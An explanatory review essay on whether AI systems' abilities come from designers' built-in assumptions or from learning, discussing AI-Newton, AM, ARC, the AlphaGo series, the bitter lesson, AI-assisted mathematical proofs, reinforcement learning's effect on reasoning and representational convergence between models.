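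AI-Newton, which Fang and colleagues described in 2025, received simulated data from 46 mechanics experiments but was not given the concepts of mass, energy or force. It proposed new quantities, kept those that made its laws simpler and more general, and arrived at Newton's second law, conservation of energy and the law of gravitation. Its designers still decided what counts as a plausible concept and how to measure generality, but those rules apply to many possible laws. AI-Newton is the best example reviewed here of a system forming physical concepts that its designers left out, though they tested it only on classical mechanics, where they already knew the correct laws.

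Building in more physics doesn't always help. Hamiltonian networks compute all motion from a learned energy function, so they conserve energy exactly. Christou and colleagues cite work by Gruver and colleagues (2022), which found that much of these networks' apparent advantage came from their choice of coordinates and from predicting accelerations. Christou and colleagues also ran their own comparison on a simulated pendulum, using the same labels and the same method of stepping through time. Deriving the motion from a learned energy function made the energy drift 39 times smaller than predicting acceleration freely, but reduced the error in the pendulum's angle by only 13 per cent. Exact conservation is also a limitation when friction slows the pendulum, because a network that keeps energy constant can't represent a swing that dies away. Researchers have since added a separate term for energy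 loss.

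## Evidence from finished systems

AI-Newton's designers already knew the laws they hoped it would find. When a system finds something nobody knew, its designers can't have built the answer in, so the achievements of finished systems are also evidence about where capabilities come from. This evidence is harder to interpret than the results of an experiment, because most such systems exist in only one version and nobody knows how they would have done without a particular assumption.

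### Lovelace's objection and a program that found numbers

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it could not originate anything but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines often surprised him, because people don't see every consequence of a fact as soon as they learn it. He also proposed building a program that resembled a child's mind and teaching it, and he expected that the teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside.

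The first reply shows only that people can build more into a program than they know, since the programmer's rules determine even the results the programmer didn't expect. The second reply shows more, because what a learning machine does also depends on what it observes, and its designers may know nothing about that.

Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM falls between the two cases. It started with about 100 simple concepts, such as sets and lists, and about 250 rules of thumb for changing concepts and judging which were worth pursuing. Lenat had not given it numbers, but it arrived at counting, multiplication and primes, and produced the conjecture that every number has only one prime factorisation.

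AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp. One program tested whether two lists were equal by comparing their first items and then applying the same test to the rest. Removing the comparison of first items leaves a test of whether the lists have the same length, which is the idea behind counting. In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown credited much of AM's success to this kind of accident. Lisp grew out of mathematics, so a small change to a short Lisp program often gives another meaningful piece of mathematics. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, had to invent rules of thumb as well as concepts. These rules took long Lisp programs to express, and small changes to those programs mostly produced nonsense until Lenat gave Eurisko a language in which the rules were short.

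Lisp was a soft bias that Lenat had supplied without realising it. It can express any computable function, so it made no concept impossible for AM. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued in 1984 that Lenat's published account did not fully match the program, which makes it harder to say how much AM found unaided.

### Situations the developer did not foresee

A program may handle cases it has never encountered because its developer anticipated them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet therefore distinguished developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. He also argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with built-in knowledge or training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given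 the assumptions and experience it starts with.

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles for this purpose. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. He intended the puzzles to require only knowledge that young children have, such as that objects persist and can be counted. The organisers keep some puzzles secret.

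OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5 per cent on the first set in December 2024, using a great deal of computation. A harder second set came out in March 2025, when the best models scored a few per cent. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 per cent on it. The third set, from March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The leading models scored below 1 per cent at its launch, though companies have released several generations of stronger models since then.

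A high score on secret puzzles means that a model found rules its developers had never seen. But the developers knew what kind of puzzle to expect, because the format is public and o3's training included puzzles from the public set. The low scores at the start of each new set suggest that this preparation matters. Scores on the second set recovered quickly, so the early scores probably did not mark a ceiling.

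### Taking human games out of Go

DeepMind's series of game-playing programs comes closest to a controlled removal of human knowledge. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one in 2016. Its successors used less and less human knowledge of the game.

| | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | AlphaZero (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | About 30 million positions | None | None |
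| Input | Stones plus features designed by Go programmers | Stones only | Pieces only |
| Symmetry of the board | Used | Used | Not used |
| Rules of the game | Given | Given | Given |
| Search through possible moves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network | Convolutional, shaped like the board | The same, with a newer design | The same |

After three days of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. A larger network, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185, against 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, the strongest version that had started from human games. A player who leads by D rating points has an expected score of

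1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

so a lead of 327 points predicts 87 per cent. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games.

To isolate the effect of human games, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained one network to imitate strong human players and another through self-play in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). The imitator predicted human moves better, but the self-taught network was the stronger player within a day. Both networks had the same design, so the limit on the imitator came from its data.

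AlphaGo Zero's design also mattered. A newer kind of convolutional network added about 600 Elo points, and having one network both choose moves and judge positions added roughly another 600. Each improvement gives an expected score of 97 per cent against the version without it. Search added even more, since the trained network was rated only 3,055 without it. The program's strength therefore depends heavily on human knowledge, though more on knowledge of learning and search than of Go.

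AlphaZero applied one method to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, a chess program that people had refined for years, it won 155 and lost 6. In 2020 MuZero removed another assumption and matched AlphaZero. Its search used learned predictions of the consequences of moves instead of the supplied rules.

If AlphaZero learned things about chess that people didn't know, people should be able to learn them from it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They searched the network's internal activity for directions that separated its chosen lines of play from worse ones, and kept as concepts those that helped teach another network and were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. Four top grandmasters tried positions illustrating these concepts,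 then studied AlphaZero's moves. All four did better on a new set of positions afterward. Practice could explain some of the gain, since there were only four players and no control group. Still, the study is rare direct evidence that a system learned structure found in neither its design nor human examples.

Such systems can still have surprising gaps. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that regularly beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program of the same type, by making it misjudge groups of stones that form a ring. The locality of convolution may contribute, because recognising a ring takes information from all the way around it. But it can't be the whole cause, since Tseng and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness in a version built on a vision transformer.

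### The bitter lesson and its critics

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton used the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision to argue that building in researchers' knowledge of a subject helps for a while, then holds progress back. In each field, methods that made better use of growing computation overtook this approach. He thought search and learning were the two methods that could keep scaling with computation, and he wanted designers to build in ways of discovering things rather than what people had already discovered.

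In *A Better Lesson*, a reply to Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, Rodney Brooks argued that learning systems still depend on human ingenuity, which now goes into designing the networks and preparing the data. People designed convolutional networks to recognize an object wherever it appears in an image, and people collect and label the training data. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, pointed out that Go is a special case because its rules let a computer generate unlimited perfect data. He expected built-in models of the world to remain necessary where data are scarce or a system has to work outside the range of its data.

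The experiments on scenes and molecules partly support both sides. MVSplat's early lead over LVSM on some measures disappeared with more data, as Sutton would expect. But the equivariant transformer in the simulation of falling objects kept its advantage at every budget, and the model that started from VGGT's three-dimensional training halved the squared error. Sutton's claim is hard to test because it concerns the long run, so a single comparison can't refute it. It also isn't clear which side large language models support. They use enormous amounts of computation, but Sutton said in 2025 that they rely on knowledge from human text and may be replaced by systems that learn from their own experience.

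### Mathematical results that nobody knew

In mathematics, it is easy to establish that a result is new and correct. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture that, among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. *The Decoder*, a news site, reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture said that a map made of polynomials has an inverse also made of polynomials if a certain determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume around each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. Even 20 whole-number coefficients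 between −5 and 5 allow about 7 × 10²⁰ maps, which would take some 21,000 years to try at a billion per second. The system that found the counterexample must have been strongly biased toward some candidates, and nobody could have written that bias down as a list of promising counterexamples.

The most famous result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, tightly limits how far the count of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Equivalently, all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on that line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a full proof that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language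 in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) estimates that this is more Lean than people have ever written.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

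These results show that a system's abilities can exceed what its designers knew. They are much weaker evidence of where those abilities came from, because human text, search and human guidance all contributed, in proportions that varied by case.

Humans gave substantial guidance in the work on the Riemann hypothesis. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge began with an easier setting and then moved to one that might let him combine two ideas. He says Claude made a key suggestion near the end. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a contrast between those months of expert-guided work and the several hundred results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems,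 so roughly one in eleven led to a solution or some progress. Reporting only the successes makes the model look more reliable than it is, but selective reporting doesn't explain how the model found the proofs it did.

A small amount of guidance can matter a lot. A hint that picks one promising approach out of a million carries only about 20 bits, yet without it a search might never finish. Even the tone of a prompt can matter. *AlphaEvolve*, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to propose changes to programs, scores the results automatically and builds on the best. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that, on 67 problems, it improved slightly on the best known solutions to 23, matched them on 36 and fell short on 8. It worked better when the prompts included encouragement, and the mathematicians who used it don't know why.

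The contribution of human text is the hardest to separate out. Anthropic says the improved bound on the zeros drew on decades of research, and Torres quotes a number theorist who thinks the full proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks the proof the least "digested" of three results announced that day, so it may take years to learn which of its ideas were new.

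*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) discusses the comparison many people draw with chess and Go. The comparison fails because AlphaZero trained without any human games, while these models were trained on much of the mathematical literature. A fair counterpart to AlphaZero would start with only axioms and a proof checker, and none of these results came from such a system.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

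The models behind these results start as base models trained to predict text. They then go through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If reinforcement learning only draws on solutions the base model could already produce, human text may still limit what the model can do. If it adds new abilities, the model could surpass its human examples, as AlphaGo Zero surpassed the network trained to imitate human players.

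Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the first view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right once in 100 attempts has a 92 per cent chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. The trained models did better than the base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On 30 problems from AIME, a mathematics contest, the base model solved four that the trained model missed in 1,024 attempts, and the trained model solved none that the base model missed.

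Lucky guesses complicate this test. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to some hard problems and found valid reasoning for most of them. But Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted only attempts with a correct answer and reasoning that another model judged correct. By that count, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME however many attempts each had.

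Longer and more varied training also changes the result. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on many kinds of task, and it solved some that the base model failed at no matter how many attempts it was given. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) controlled exactly what their model knew by inventing functions that rearrange strings of letters. Once the model knew the individual functions, reinforcement learning on combinations of two taught it to handle longer combinations, but training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not.

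A controlled study from December 2025 by Zhang, Neubig and Yue helps reconcile these findings. They built the pre-training data and found that reinforcement learning added real ability only when pre-training had left room for improvement and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could do. Reinforcement learning could carry a skill into a new context only if pre-training had included at least a little of that context. These results agree with Ran-Milo and colleagues' proof that a transformer learns to follow long chains only if enough of its training examples are easy.

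A method that learns from rewarded attempts can learn only if some attempts succeed. If each attempt has a one in a billion chance of success, a million attempts have only a one in 1,000 chance of producing anything to reward. The base model's initial probabilities can then act as a hard limit, even though they don't rule out the solution. Training first on easier problems that lead up to the hard one removes that limit, and so far people have usually chosen those problems.

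### AI that helps design AI

Models do a growing share of the design work, so fewer of a system's built-in biases may come from people. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI reported in November that when its agents received research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they finished about 46 per cent without help.

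These figures measure work rather than assumptions, and much of that work is writing code and watching training runs, which may leave a model's inductive bias unchanged. People also still set the goals and approve the results. But Teney and colleagues' activation functions show that a computer can already choose a bias that no person proposed, and AlphaEvolve searches through programs in a similar way.

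If a model chooses its successor's architecture, the successor's biases come partly from what the first model learned. Some of that will come from human text, and some from experiments the model ran itself. The argument that AI can advance only as fast as people think of new assumptions then loses its main premise. The new designs would still have biases, and possibly ceilings, but perhaps no person would know what they were.

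### Whether different models converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the internal representations of networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's view that the things people see are shadows of ideal forms. If people's design choices determined what networks learn, networks with different designs should instead end up with different representations.

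In their main test, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to image models and the captions to language models. For each picture, they found the ten others that an image model represented most similarly. They then found the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption, and counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models matched the image models more closely. The highest score was 0.16, or about 1.6 matches out of ten, while chance would give 0.1 matches. They leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

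They suggest three causes. A model that has to do many tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from, a bigger model is more likely to be able to express the best one, and a preference for simple functions steers models to the same choice. They also prove convergence for an idealised learner that judges which observations occur close together in time. It ends up representing the similarity of a and b as

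log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

up to a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability of seeing both. If pictures and words each recorded every event exactly, these probabilities would be the same for both, and so would the similarities. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so the proof doesn't cover them.

### What remains after correcting the measurements

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity between models rise with model size even when their representations are unrelated. One such measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how each model relates all the inputs to one another and runs from 0 to 1. If two models of width d represent each of n inputs by d independent random numbers, their CKA is about d / (n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.43 for a width of 768 and 0.80 for a width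 of 4,096. The effect is smaller for real features because they depend on one another. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by repeatedly shuffling which caption belonged to which picture, recomputing the best score each time, and measuring how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which things are close together, but not on the distances or the overall arrangement, and they call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

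Even the local agreement may be coarse. With few pictures to choose from, two models can agree that one car is most like another because there are no better candidates. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million pictures in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap among ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, which is below one in a million, but it amounts to less than one shared neighbour for every ten pictures. The overlap between models trained on the same kind of data stayed stable as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently, and that neither stronger language models nor richer captions close the gap.

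Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that both corrections go too far. Ten neighbours out of 15 million cover a much smaller region than ten out of 1,024, so the larger test measures agreement at a finer scale. The overlap stays nearly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection. They also partly attribute the loss of the global trend to the correction for choosing the best layer. For one family of language models, that correction changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, the trend kept its original direction. Global convergence therefore remains an open question, but agreement on broad categories appears in every version of the test.

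### Shared data and shared designs

Convergence is evidence of learning from the world only if nothing else made the models alike, and many of them share an architecture. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models from eight families and found that average similarity (CKA) was 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones, so training made them less alike by this measure. Because the study used 800 problems and models with up to several thousand numbers per layer, chance may account for part of the 0.864. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that architecture type predicted CKA similarity better than developer or data source did, but found no such difference when it measured similarity by neighbour overlap.

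Usama and Chang also trained a readout to judge from one model's activity whether its answer was right. On other models, the readout was correct 66 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for always giving the more common verdict. Removing the relevant activity changed at most 5.5 per cent of the answers. Models can contain the same information without relying on it, as with XFactor's camera poses.

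Shared data can explain why an image model and a language model represent the same things as alike. Architecture hardly can, because nothing in an untrained network connects a picture of a dog with the word "dog". In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) varied how much the training data and tasks of different models overlapped. More overlap of either kind went with more similar representations, and combining the two had the strongest effect.

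Datasets can also be related without sharing any files. People photograph things that interest them, with cameras that record the light human eyes can see, and they write about the same things in categories that suit human purposes. An image model and a language model could therefore represent things similarly because both learned how people divide up the world. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that researchers may favour systems that represent things as people do.

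The models' agreement may still reflect real structure in the world despite this objection. Dogs resemble one another whether or not anybody photographs them, and a category that people find useful usually reflects something real. But the existing comparisons can't separate the effect of that structure from the effect of human selection. Comparing models trained on data that nobody framed or described, such as continuous recordings from randomly placed sensors of different kinds, would separate the two effects better. If those models agreed on categories that people don't use, human selection could not explain their agreement.
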